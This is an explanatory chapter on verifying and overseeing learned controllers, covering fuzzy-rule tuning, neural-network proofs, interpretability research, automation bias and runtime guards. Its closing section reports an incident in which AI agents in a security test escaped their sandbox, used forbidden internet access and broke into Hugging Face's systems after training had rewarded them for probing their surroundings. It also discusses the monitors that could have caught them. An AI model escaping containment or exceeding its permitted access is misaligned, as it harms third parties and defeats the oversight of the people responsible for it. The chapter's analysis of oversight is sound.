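To tune a fuzzy controller, engineers let a program adjust the membership functions, the rules' conclusions or both until the output matches recorded data or the controller does well in a simulation. Because the program's score depends only on the output, tuning can move the set called "high" away from the values that people call high.

Suppose a machine needs 10 per cent cooling at any temperature up to 85 degrees, then steadily more, reaching 100 per cent at 100 degrees. An engineer writes three rules: cool at 10 per cent if the temperature is low, at 10 per cent if it is medium and at 100 per cent if it is high. The sets are triangles like the pendulum's, centred at 0, 50 and 100 degrees. The output follows a straight line between neighbouring centres, so the cooling starts to increase at 50 degrees and reaches 55 per cent at 75, where the machine needs only 10.

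A tuning program can correct this by moving the centre of "medium" to 85, which makes the output right at every temperature. The rule still reads "if the temperature is medium, cool at 10 per cent", but membership in "medium" is now 1 at 85 degrees and only 0.59 at 50 degrees.

The program moved the centre of "medium" to the point where the response has to bend, regardless of what people mean by the word. This does no harm until somebody relies on the word's usual meaning. If another engineer, taking "medium" to mean about 50 degrees, later adds the rule "if the temperature is medium and the pump is off, wait for the operator", the controller will apply it in full at 85 degrees.

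Most of the earlier checks still work on a tuned controller, because it consists of the same kind of formulas with different numbers. Engineers can search it for gaps, contradictions and dead rules, and can use an SMT solver to prove properties of it, but they have to repeat these checks after every round of tuning. They lose the expert's approval of the rules as sentences, because an expert who agreed to "medium, so 10 per cent" agreed to something the controller no longer does. To get a meaningful approval, engineers can limit how far the tuning may move each curve, print the numbers next to the words, and ask the expert again after tuning.

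In *Does machine learning need fuzzy logic?*, computer scientist Eyke Hüllermeier (2015) disputes most claims that learned fuzzy models are easy to understand and calls their interpretability a myth. He argues that fuzzy sets fitted to data depend on the sample, so another sample would put different sets under the same labels. The data may not even contain the groups that the labels suggest. People's ages, for instance, don't fall into three clusters that match "young", "middle-aged" and "old".

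He also doubts that rules are easier to understand than formulas. Medical researchers rarely use rule models but are fond of logistic regression, a formula in which each coefficient gives the direction and strength of the influence of one factor, such as smoking. He points out that "petal length is medium" tells most people less than "petal length is between 3.5 and 5.1". The tuned cooling rule has the same problem, and giving its ranges in numbers would help.

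Hüllermeier (2017), in *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, traces the reputation of fuzzy rules to small models that experts wrote themselves, which closely matched what those experts had in mind. When a program derives the rules from data, the expert goes from being the model's "producer" to being its "consumer", and has to work out what the model means like anybody else.

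Both articles are opinion pieces based on his experience as a researcher and reviewer, and he didn't test how well people understand learned rules. By his account, hardly anybody else had either, so the claim that learned fuzzy rules are readable has little support. He aims his criticism at models built entirely from data. He describes a compromise in which an expert writes the rules and a program sets only the numbers, and reports that it worked well for a model of textile dyeing.

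In the dyeing example, eight rules written by an expert predict the strength of the colour from the dye concentration, the temperature and the time. If each input has only the sets that the rules mention, there are 12 combinations, and three of them have no rule. Two rules also partly contradict each other. When the temperature is medium and the concentration is high, one predicts a strong colour, but the other predicts a medium one if the time is short. The expert's rules therefore have the usual faults, but every rule is about something a dyer knows, and the expert can quickly settle the contradiction.

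### A fuzzy tree with protected meanings

In a genetic fuzzy tree, where one small system passes its output to another, tuning can also change what the intermediate numbers mean. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*. Their tree only predicts how many more flights a jet engine can make before it fails, but a controller could use the same design.

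The data come from a simulator that flies every engine until it breaks down. There are 99 engines and 7,473 flights, and the tree sees 13 sensor readings per flight, each averaged over the time at cruise. It works in four layers:

1. Ten small systems estimate the health of five components, with two values for most purposes per component (efficiency and flow). Each system reads three sensors with three fuzzy sets per sensor, so it has 27 rules.
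2. A fixed calculation turns the health values into a damage index for each component, from 0 to 1.
3. Two systems combine the indices of the components on each of the engine's two shafts.
4. A last system combines the two shafts into a number of remaining flights.

The whole tree has 411 rules and 333 adjustable parameters. Henry and colleagues fitted 270 of these parameters, the conclusions of the first-layer rules, to the simulator's true health values and then froze them. The damage calculation uses thresholds taken from the worn components in the training data. Damage is 1 for health values in the worst tenth, 0.5 at the median and 0 in the best tenth, and it varies linearly in between. The search for better predictions of remaining life could adjust only the other 63 parameters, in the upper two layers, so it couldn't turn "compressor damage" into some other quantity that happened to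 predict failure better.

This protection makes the predictions less accurate. On engines in which all five components wear out, the protected version had a typical error (root-mean-square error) of 8.07 flights. When Henry and colleagues replaced the fixed damage calculation with one fitted to remaining life, the error fell to 6.78. They also compared the two versions engine by engine on the 11 engines held out of training, and the protected version was worse by 2.14 flights on average, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.13 to 3.34. They conclude that the protection adds about 1.3 flights of error, which is the difference between the two overall errors. The engine-by-engine figure is the better one for deciding whether to use the protection, though it comes from only 11 engines.

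The tree did much worse on engines with isolated fan faults. Henry and colleagues withheld each group of engines from training in turn and tested the tree on it. The error was between 10 and 13 flights for every group except the one with isolated fan faults, where it was 19.59. The predictions were also too optimistic, which is the dangerous direction.

Henry and colleagues argue that the tree at least makes this failure visible, because the damage index rises only part of the way while the engine approaches breakdown. An index that levels off is suspicious in the simulator, where wear never stops, but in an airline's engine it might equally mean that the damage has stabilized. The study's search through all 286 groups of three sensors for each of the ten health values gives a better warning, because it found no group that could estimate the health of the fan or the low-pressure compressor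 well enough. This may be because the engine's control system holds the fan speed steady at cruise, which hides the wear. Maintenance staff could learn from this result, before any engine fails, not to rely on the tree for fan faults.

The sensors could read three of the ten health values clearly and three marginally, while the other four failed the test. The frozen layer still has a system labelled "fan efficiency", though it doesn't measure fan efficiency well. Freezing the layer stops later training from changing what the system is meant to measure, but it doesn't add information missing from the sensor readings.

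Henry and colleagues report that they ran no solver, but they list four properties that somebody could prove, including that the predicted life stays within its range and never increases as damage increases. The range is easy to prove by hand, since each system's output is a weighted average and can't be larger than its largest conclusion. However, a proof about the tree would leave out the steps before it. The program smooths the readings by giving each new flight a weight of a quarter, so the smoothed reading takes three flights to cover 58 per cent of a sudden change and eight to cover 90 per cent. A proof that "a failed component means no remaining life" would hold even while the smoothed readings didn't yet show the failure.

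The manufacturer, Thales, is less cautious in *Genetic Fuzzy Tree AI toolkit for critical decisions*, which advertises fuzzy trees as a technology that "can be inherently fully understood, trusted and formally verified". Thales' own researchers found that their trained StarCraft tree violated three of its four requirements. They could find and repair the violations because someone had written the requirements and run the solver, steps that are not inherent in a fuzzy tree.

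The protected tree was also less accurate than some opaque models. The closest comparison is a neural network with 10,631 parameters, which had an error of 8.20 flights across all fault types, compared with 11.51 for the tree. Henry and colleagues warn against ranking the two because the inputs differ and they capped the remaining life, which lowers the tree's error.

### From fuzzy rules to neural networks

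A neural network calculates its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the data or earn a good score.

A network with a single ReLU can do exactly the same job as the tuned cooling controller:

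$$y = 10 + 6 \max(0,\ x - 85).$$

This gives 10 per cent at 85 degrees and 100 per cent at 100 degrees. The formula is arguably clearer than the three rules because it includes the number 85, which the rules replace with the word "medium". So the arithmetic of neural networks is not mysterious. They become hard to check when they have too many units, when nobody has said what the numbers inside them stand for, and when engineers use them for tasks nobody can specify.

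The number of units matters because each ReLU either passes its total on or blocks it. For a fixed pattern of passing and blocking, the network is one linear formula, much like one of the pendulum controller's 36 cells. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so a solver can't check them one by one.

### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that a solver often doesn't need to. The paper examined networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. The system's designers had first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft computers. Forty-five networks with 300 ReLUs each could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network uses five measurements, such as the distance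 to the other aircraft (the intruder), to score five options: "clear of conflict", which means carry on, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

General-purpose solvers were no use. Katz and colleagues put eight simple questions about two of the networks to Z3, the solver that had checked the pendulum, and it answered none of them within four hours each. Their own solver treats ReLUs as a special kind of constraint and splits a problem into "passing" and "blocking" only when it has to. It answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. They then checked ten more serious requirements, including these:

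| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores within a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, never advise "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks |
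| If the vertical separation is large, never advise a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", advise only that or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the 1 network tested |

The proofs for the first requirement took about four and a half days of computing. The 35 violations of the second were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice and the requirement didn't account for that. The last violation was a real fault, a mismatch with the original table that had also appeared in simulations.

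Katz and colleagues expected the developers to correct that fault by retraining the network. Unlike the repair to the StarCraft tree, which changed one rule, retraining can change weights throughout the network, so none of the proofs about the old version apply to the new one.

The proofs had two other limits. The solver used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves a small possibility of a wrong answer. They also proved only what advice the networks give, not whether an aircraft that follows the advice stays clear of the other aircraft.

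### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers now compare neural-network verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The collision-avoidance networks are still among the test problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each property. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to carry out such proofs in a commercial toolbox.

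The best tools calculate bounds on the network's output. Suppose a network with two ReLUs outputs $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, and the output must stay below 1.5 for $x$ between -1 and 1. The simplest version of the method bounds each ReLU separately. Each gives at most 1, so the output is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the requirement. The tool then splits the range at zero. When $x$ is positive, the second ReLU gives 0, so the output is at most 1. When $x$ is negative, the first ReLU gives 0, so the output is again at most 1, and the requirement is proved. Real tools calculate tighter bounds and work through huge numbers of splits on graphics processors.

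A success rate of 94 per cent sounds reassuring, but the problems differ enormously in what they ask:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor, with its Lyapunov function | 275 | The Lyapunov function shows stability in a given region |
| Safety certificates for common control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The plant stays within its constraints |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable in given situations |
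| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | The label stays the same when pixels change slightly |

The properties closest to what a control engineer wants, stability and staying within limits, are proved for the smallest networks. The quadrotor problem also includes a second network, trained to imitate the quadrotor's motion. The proof therefore covers this imitation rather than the quadrotor itself, just as the pendulum proofs covered an equation without friction.

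For the large image classifiers, verification usually checks that small changes to an image don't change the label, which doesn't show that the label is right. Two image networks in the competition classify only about 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Other networks are trained with methods designed to make proofs of stability easier. In a standard test with small images, the best of these classified about 85 per cent of the images correctly, but stability was proved for only 60 per cent. For 14 per cent, α,β-CROWN had no answer after 1,000 seconds.

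The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample in the main track. The winner had one, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and a new tool called Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The organizers include some problems with known answers to catch such errors, and in the long run they want each tool to produce a proof that another program can check. Such proofs would be especially welcome for Vibecheck, which came second. Its developers had the AI system Claude write it over two months, and although it has no incorrect results on the list, people relying on AI-written code may want a separate check of its answers.

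Because of rounding, a proof about a network may also fail to hold for the machine that runs it. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the limit can be valid when one program runs the network and invalid when another does. The problem is worse on small control computers, which often store the weights as short whole numbers. Bachiri (2025), in *Optimization and Code Verification for Embedded Systems Based on Intelligent Controllers*, explains that the rounding errors can build up from layer to layer and affect the decision. Verifying such a network exactly is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as verifying a fuzzy decision tree, which is NP-complete, and probably harder. Bachiri avoids exact verification by using a method that never proves a false property but sometimes fails to prove a true one.

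### Numbers without names

A solver can prove requirements about a network without anyone knowing what the numbers inside it mean, as Katz and colleagues showed, but people need the meaning for other work, such as finding the fault behind a bad command. When Assilian's steam engine fluctuated, he looked up which rules had been active and found the one that was wrong. An engineer can list every active ReLU behind a bad command just as easily, but the list consists of unlabelled numbers, and most of them also contribute to thousands of good commands.

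Missing knowledge is also harder to notice. A kiln operator who reads the nine rules for fuel may well object that falling torque can also mean melted material, but no operator can spot such an omission by reading 13,000 weights. The solver won't reveal it either, because it checks only the requirements that somebody thought to specify. Engineers therefore depend more on the list of requirements when the controller is learned, yet they have lost one of the best ways to find out that the list is incomplete.

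### Tasks that nobody can specify

Collision avoidance is unusually easy to specify because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and the original table lists the right advice. For a controller that works from camera images, nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a runway or a pedestrian, which is why engineers use learning for these tasks.

One problem in the 2026 competition shows a partial way around this. A network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The researchers attached a second network that generates the image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. This let them state properties in terms of positions and headings instead of pixels. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate. If that network never learned to generate a wet taxiway or a parked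 lorry, the proof doesn't apply to real camera images that show one.

The same difficulty arises in another set of problems, which concerns small networks that sort sentences, for instance to recognize risky medical questions to a chatbot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is treated as a point. The researchers rephrase the sentence in various ways and draw a box around the resulting points. The verifier can prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box, but not that the box contains every way a frightened patient might ask the question.

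Even when engineers manage to write a requirement, it may be very narrow. One of Bachiri's requirements for an automated car says that it must slow down smoothly in the third lane if one car is at least 20 metres ahead and another at least 7 metres to the right, provided their relative speeds stay between -2.5 and 1.5 metres per second for at least five time steps. A solver can work with this requirement, but describing safe driving would take a great many like it, and nobody knows how to tell when the list is complete.

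### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should avoid these problems in important decisions by building models they can follow from the start instead of using opaque ones. She objects in particular to the common practice of training an opaque model first and explaining it afterwards. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it imitated the first perfectly, the first would be unnecessary, so it must be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which.

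*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position and gives a historical reason why people default to opaque models. Machine learning grew up on tasks such as recognizing handwriting and placing advertisements, where a mistake does little harm. Most people who use it for serious decisions never try to build a readable model, so they can't know whether an opaque one is more accurate. The tutorial questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model.

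The turbofan study is a fair test of this advice because Henry and colleagues tried to follow it. Their model names the failing component in some cases and indicates where it may be unreliable, but its predictions are less accurate by one or two flights. That trade-off may be worthwhile for planning maintenance. However, the model didn't match the most accurate networks, so the study doesn't support the stronger claim that a readable model can always do as well.

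Rudin's critics usually reply that her argument works best for data in which each input already means something, such as a temperature or a patient's age. For images and speech, large neural networks are far more accurate than any set of rules that people have written. Rudin answers that researchers can also build readable networks for images, such as ones that show which parts of known pictures they matched to the new image to choose its label. This helps, but a person checking the label still has to trust the network's calculation of how similar the parts are.

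The objection is weak for most controllers in industrial use. A kiln controller that takes nine measurements does not need image recognition. If a machine does need a camera, designers can use a neural network to estimate distance and readable rules to decide when to brake. They can then check the rules with all the methods used for fuzzy controllers. But the machine will still brake too late if the network estimates 80 metres when the distance is 30.

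Other critics defend explanation methods as a way of finding faults. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) marked the parts of each picture that had most influenced an image classifier, and discovered that it recognized horses partly by a photographer's tag in the corner. Accuracy tests had missed this because the test pictures had the same tag. But Adebayo and colleagues had shown in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some methods of this kind highlight almost the same parts of a picture after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, so the highlighting can't be explaining what the network learned. An explanation method is useful when it finds a fault, but a plausible explanation of a correct answer is weak evidence that the network will be right next time.

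### Reading the inside of large models

Interpretability researchers try to read the network itself instead of imitating it from outside. Most of their recent work concerns large language models, in which a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. To separate these, researchers train an additional network called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the numbers $a$ in one layer of the model as

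$$a \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and only a few of the strengths $f_i$ are above zero at a time. The researchers then look at the texts that give a feature a high strength and name it after what they have in common.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), researchers at the AI company Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers turned its strength up, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model says and isn't just a pattern they imagined. Hüllermeier's warning still applies, because the features were chosen in training to reproduce the model's internal activations, and people named them afterwards.

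A year later, Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how features act on one another. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers reported that their tracing gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the same year, a team at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal numbers. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

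These studies examined models from 2024, and newer methods may reveal more. A reviewer who receives such an analysis of a learned controller should ask how much of each command it explains. If researchers find a feature for "obstacle ahead" in a driving network, and the car brakes when they amplify it, they have useful evidence that the network detects obstacles. But the network may still ignore obstacles when the sun is low, even if the researchers find no feature for that behavior.

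## Keeping people in control of a system they cannot read

An operator can run a machine safely without knowing everything that happens inside its controller, but the people in charge must be able to predict what the controller will do, notice when it is going wrong, find out why, and intervene in time. Being able to read the controller helps much more with some of these tasks than others.

### One fault in two controllers

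The cooling controller described earlier should raise the cooling from 10 per cent at 85 degrees to 100 per cent at 100 degrees. If it also measured the outside air temperature, it could have a fault that kept the cooling at 10 per cent on freezing days, however hot the machine got.

A fuzzy controller might contain the faulty rule "if the outside air is freezing, cool at 10 per cent". An engineer who had never seen the machine overheat in winter added it and limited the other rules to warmer days. A neural network could learn the same behaviour if its training records included no hot machine on a freezing day. One January morning, a bearing starts to seize and the machine heats up by 3 degrees a minute. It will be beyond repair above 110 degrees.

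Anyone who reads the fuzzy rule can predict this fault. An engineer can also run a copy of the network on any inputs, and if there are only two inputs, a chart of the network's commands shows the fault just as clearly. With nine measurements and ten values for each, the chart would need a billion entries, while the fuzzy rule would still take up one line. But an operator might read that line and agree with it, because it fits every freezing day they remember.

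That morning, the two controllers look the same from the control room. With either one, the temperature climbs while the cooling stays at 10 per cent. Whether anyone notices depends mostly on the display, the alarms and what else the operator has to do. The fuzzy controller can also show which rule is active, and seeing that might make somebody suspicious.

The difference is greatest when engineers look for the cause. With the fuzzy controller, they only have to read the one active rule in the log. With the network, they have to experiment on a copy unless interpretability researchers have labelled the relevant parts. When the machine is at 95 degrees and the outside air is at -5, the network sets cooling to 10 per cent. When the engineers change the outside air to 15 degrees, cooling rises to the correct 70 per cent. They then know what triggered this failure, but not whether some other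 condition has the same effect. They can repair the fuzzy controller by editing its rules and repeating the checks. To repair the network, they have to retrain it on examples of a hot machine on a cold day, then repeat every test and proof.

Being able to read the controller does not make intervention faster. If an alarm sounds at 95 degrees, the machine reaches 110 five minutes later under either controller. Full cooling takes several minutes to stop the rise, so the operator has about 100 seconds to order it. Acting that quickly requires a manual switch that bypasses the controller and an operator who has practised using it.

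### Do people catch the mistakes of a model they can read?

Advocates of readable models often expect that a supervisor who can follow a model's calculation will catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that adds up fixed amounts for an apartment's features.

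In the first experiment, four groups of people saw a model's predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and the researchers either showed its formula or hid it. The two-feature model added \$350,000 for each bathroom and \$1,000 for each square foot. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the four groups with a model saw the same predictions, so any difference among those four came from how the researchers presented the model.

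For each of 12 apartments, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments, each with one bedroom, were meant to trip participants up. One had two bathrooms. The other, which the researchers had invented, had three bathrooms, which alone added \$1.05 million to its predicted price.

People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly better at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula corrected the excessive price less than those who didn't (p = 0.003). Later experiments varied the set-up:

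| People | Set-up | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected less |
| 750 | Prices divided by ten | Corrected less |
| 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 800 | No warning about unusual apartments | Corrected less |
| (same experiment) | Warning about unusual apartments | No significant difference |

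The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The results with the warning fit this explanation but don't prove it. The evidence on large errors comes from only a few strange apartments. The participants were members of the public who earned at most \$2.50 and faced no danger, and a kiln operator with years of experience might do better. Still, the results are a good reason not to count readability as a safeguard until somebody has tested it with the actual operators.

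They also suggest two easy improvements. The display can warn when the inputs are unusual, such as a hot machine on a freezing day. When the plant is slow enough, operators can decide what they would do before they see the controller's command.

Readability did help the researchers in these experiments. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the formula that it put too much value on bathrooms. An engineer reviewing a rule base has the same advantage, and has time to search for bad cases before anyone depends on the controller.

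More recent studies of doctors point to a related problem, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the chatbot's answers. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the others, even though all of them had taken a course on using AI and the chatbot gave explanations in fluent English.

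Supervisors can also lose the skill they need to take over. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22 per cent after. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Neither study took place in a control room, but both suggest that assigning a person to watch a screen may not be enough to meet a legal duty of human oversight.

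### Runtime guards

When people might have only 100 seconds to react, engineers can let a runtime guard make the switch. The usual design is called Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on dangerous systems and for updating controllers while they run. It has three parts:

- a complex controller, which normally runs the plant and comes with no guarantee of safety;
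- a simple fallback controller, which engineers have checked thoroughly;
- a switching rule, which decides when the fallback takes over.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that the fallback may perform worse than the complex controller, as long as it keeps the plant stable and safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the principle as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes commands, but they reach the plant only while the guard's conditions hold.

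This makes verification much easier, because engineers only have to prove that the fallback can return the plant to a safe state and that the guard switches to it early enough. They don't have to prove anything about the network's thousands of weights. A small fuzzy controller whose rules people have read and whose stability they have proved could be a good fallback for a learned one. A trip system is a simpler version of the same idea, with a shutdown as the fallback.

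#### Setting the limit

For the cooling machine, the fallback is full cooling, and the guard has to switch to it early enough to keep the temperature from passing 110 degrees. Suppose the machine can heat up by at most 3 degrees a minute. Up to 10 seconds can pass between readings, the thermometer lags by 20 seconds, and the pump takes 30 seconds to reach full flow. These delays can add up to a minute, during which the temperature can rise by 3 degrees.

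Full cooling then slows the rise steadily and stops it after 4 minutes. The average rate over that time is 1.5 degrees a minute, which adds 6 degrees. Allowing 1 degree for thermometer error gives a switching limit of

$$110 - 3 \times 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 4 - 1 = 100 \text{ degrees}.$$

With this limit, the guard would have saved the machine on the January morning without using the outside air temperature. If an operator had to make the switch instead and took five minutes to notice and decide, the machine would heat up by another 15 degrees, so the alarm would have to sound at 85 degrees. The machine may often reach that temperature in normal use, and the operator would probably learn to ignore the alarm.

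The calculation depends heavily on the worst heating rate. Suppose a seizing bearing can actually heat the machine by 6 degrees a minute, and full cooling slows the rise at the same pace as before. Stopping the rise then takes 8 minutes instead of 4, and the temperature climbs 24 degrees in that time. With another 6 degrees for the delay and 1 for the thermometer, the limit should be 79. If the guard were set to 100, the temperature could reach 131 even though the guard switched as designed.

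A more elaborate guard also measures how fast the temperature is rising. At 1 degree a minute, it could wait until about 107 degrees to switch, because the temperature would rise only 1 degree during the one-minute delay and another 0.7 while the cooling took effect. This avoids many unnecessary switches, but it is safe only if the heating can't speed up much during the delay. Some guards calculate every state the plant could reach in the near future, provided the computer is fast enough.

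*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that safe switching is limited by how well engineers know the fallback's region of attraction, the set of states from which it can recover. A guard based on a proof that covers only a small part of this region would take over far too often. That is safe in principle, but people may switch off a guard that keeps interrupting them.

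The guard also needs a rule for handing control back. If it returned control as soon as the machine cooled to 99 degrees, the faulty controller would reduce the cooling to 10 per cent and the temperature would soon be back at 100. Waiting for a lower temperature would slow this cycle but not end it, so after an unexplained switch it is better to require a person's approval before returning control.

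#### If the guard's sensors fail

The guard needs its own temperature sensor. Suppose it shares a thermometer with the controller, and the reading sticks at 80 degrees. Even a controller without the winter fault sets cooling to only 10 per cent, and the guard doesn't switch. The machine overheats while every number on the screen looks normal.

If two thermometers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. The guard can use the higher reading, since too much cooling does little harm here. With three thermometers, it can use the middle reading. If the readings are 80, 101 and 102, the middle value is 101, and the guard switches correctly despite the frozen sensor. But if the same power failure or bad batch of parts freezes two of them at 80, the middle value is 80 and the guard does nothing. Using different types of sensors on separate power supplies makes this less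 likely.

Losing all the readings is easy to handle on this machine because the guard can order full cooling. Not every plant has a harmless default. The braking logic of the Warsaw Airbus was in effect a runtime guard, and blocking reverse thrust was the safe choice in the air but the wrong one on the runway. A guard also can't help if the fallback's actuator has failed, as with the insulin pump's bent needles.

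### Fuzzy rules that guard a camera

A guard is harder to build for a machine that relies on a camera, because the guard needs the distance to an obstacle, and that distance may come from the network it is supposed to guard against. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses fuzzy rules to judge when people can trust a camera system that detects other cars.

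Salvi and colleagues' monitor uses eight conditions, including the weather, the time of day and the brightness of the picture, to predict whether the detector will miss something. A program learned the monitor's 10 rules from 6,127 road pictures. Each rule covers conditions similar to a typical example, such as a clear day on a city street. Eight rules predicted reliable detection and two predicted misses, so the researchers excluded the conditions in those two from the detector's operating domain.

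In the example they studied, a car is stopped ahead. The system loses track of the car after 9 missed detections in a row, and 5 more lead to a crash. At 10 pictures a second, the rate they use in another calculation, the crash comes half a second after the system loses the car. A human driver can't take over in that time, so the monitor has to recognize bad conditions before the misses start.

It did not do this successfully. Salvi and colleagues compared it with other monitors on new pictures from within the operating domain, and counted the misses that could lead to a crash:

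| Monitor | Dangerous misses caught | Dangerous misses left | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

All figures are shares of the pictures tested. The fuzzy monitor caught no dangerous misses and left the most uncaught, despite the abstract's claim that it improved safety more than its rivals. It caused few needless interventions because it rarely intervened. Salvi and colleagues argue that there was little left to gain in a domain that already excluded the worst conditions, but dangerous misses still occurred in about one picture in 200. The comparison also may not be entirely fair. If every monitor saw the same pictures, the first two columns should add up to the same total for each, but the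 totals range from 0.38 to 0.57 per cent.

The safety calculation that goes with the rules doesn't help much either. It estimates about one dangerous miss in 2,000 pictures and assumes that each causes a crash, which would mean 18 crashes an hour at 10 pictures a second. That crash rate is obviously too high, since the system tolerates several misses in a row, but the calculation can't support a claim that the car is safe.

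The monitor also shares a sensor with the system it guards, because five of its eight conditions come from the camera picture. The other three, the weather, scene and time of day, came from labels in the data set, so a real car would need another source for them. Anyone can read the rules and see which conditions they exclude, but one rule excludes a certain kind of overcast day on a city street without showing why the detector fails there.

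### Two late discoveries at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was slow to discover two incidents involving agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Agents are not industrial controllers, but the incidents show how the four abilities can fail when people supervise a system they can't read.

The better-documented case began with tests of how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. As OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes, agents escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. Its staff had seen several earlier signs:

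| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to agents in a security test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An outage and signs of a break-in on an internal server | Staff rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on 7 July |
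| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of an attack | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to check on its own data |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | Staff stopped the tests and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files |

Opacity explains little of this delay. The agents wrote out their reasoning in ordinary English as they worked, and investigators later found it quite explicit. OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read such reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate after studying the incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform on a new kind of attack. On 27 June, people had also noticed the activity,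 traced it to the agents and could have stopped the test.

The model's opacity matters more in explaining why nobody predicted the attack. OpenAI found afterwards that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings during training, and that some had earned rewards for it. Nobody could have read this tendency from the model's weights, but it was visible in the training records, and a review at the time might have found it. Good monitoring is more important when a model is opaque, because engineers have few other ways to learn what training has produced.

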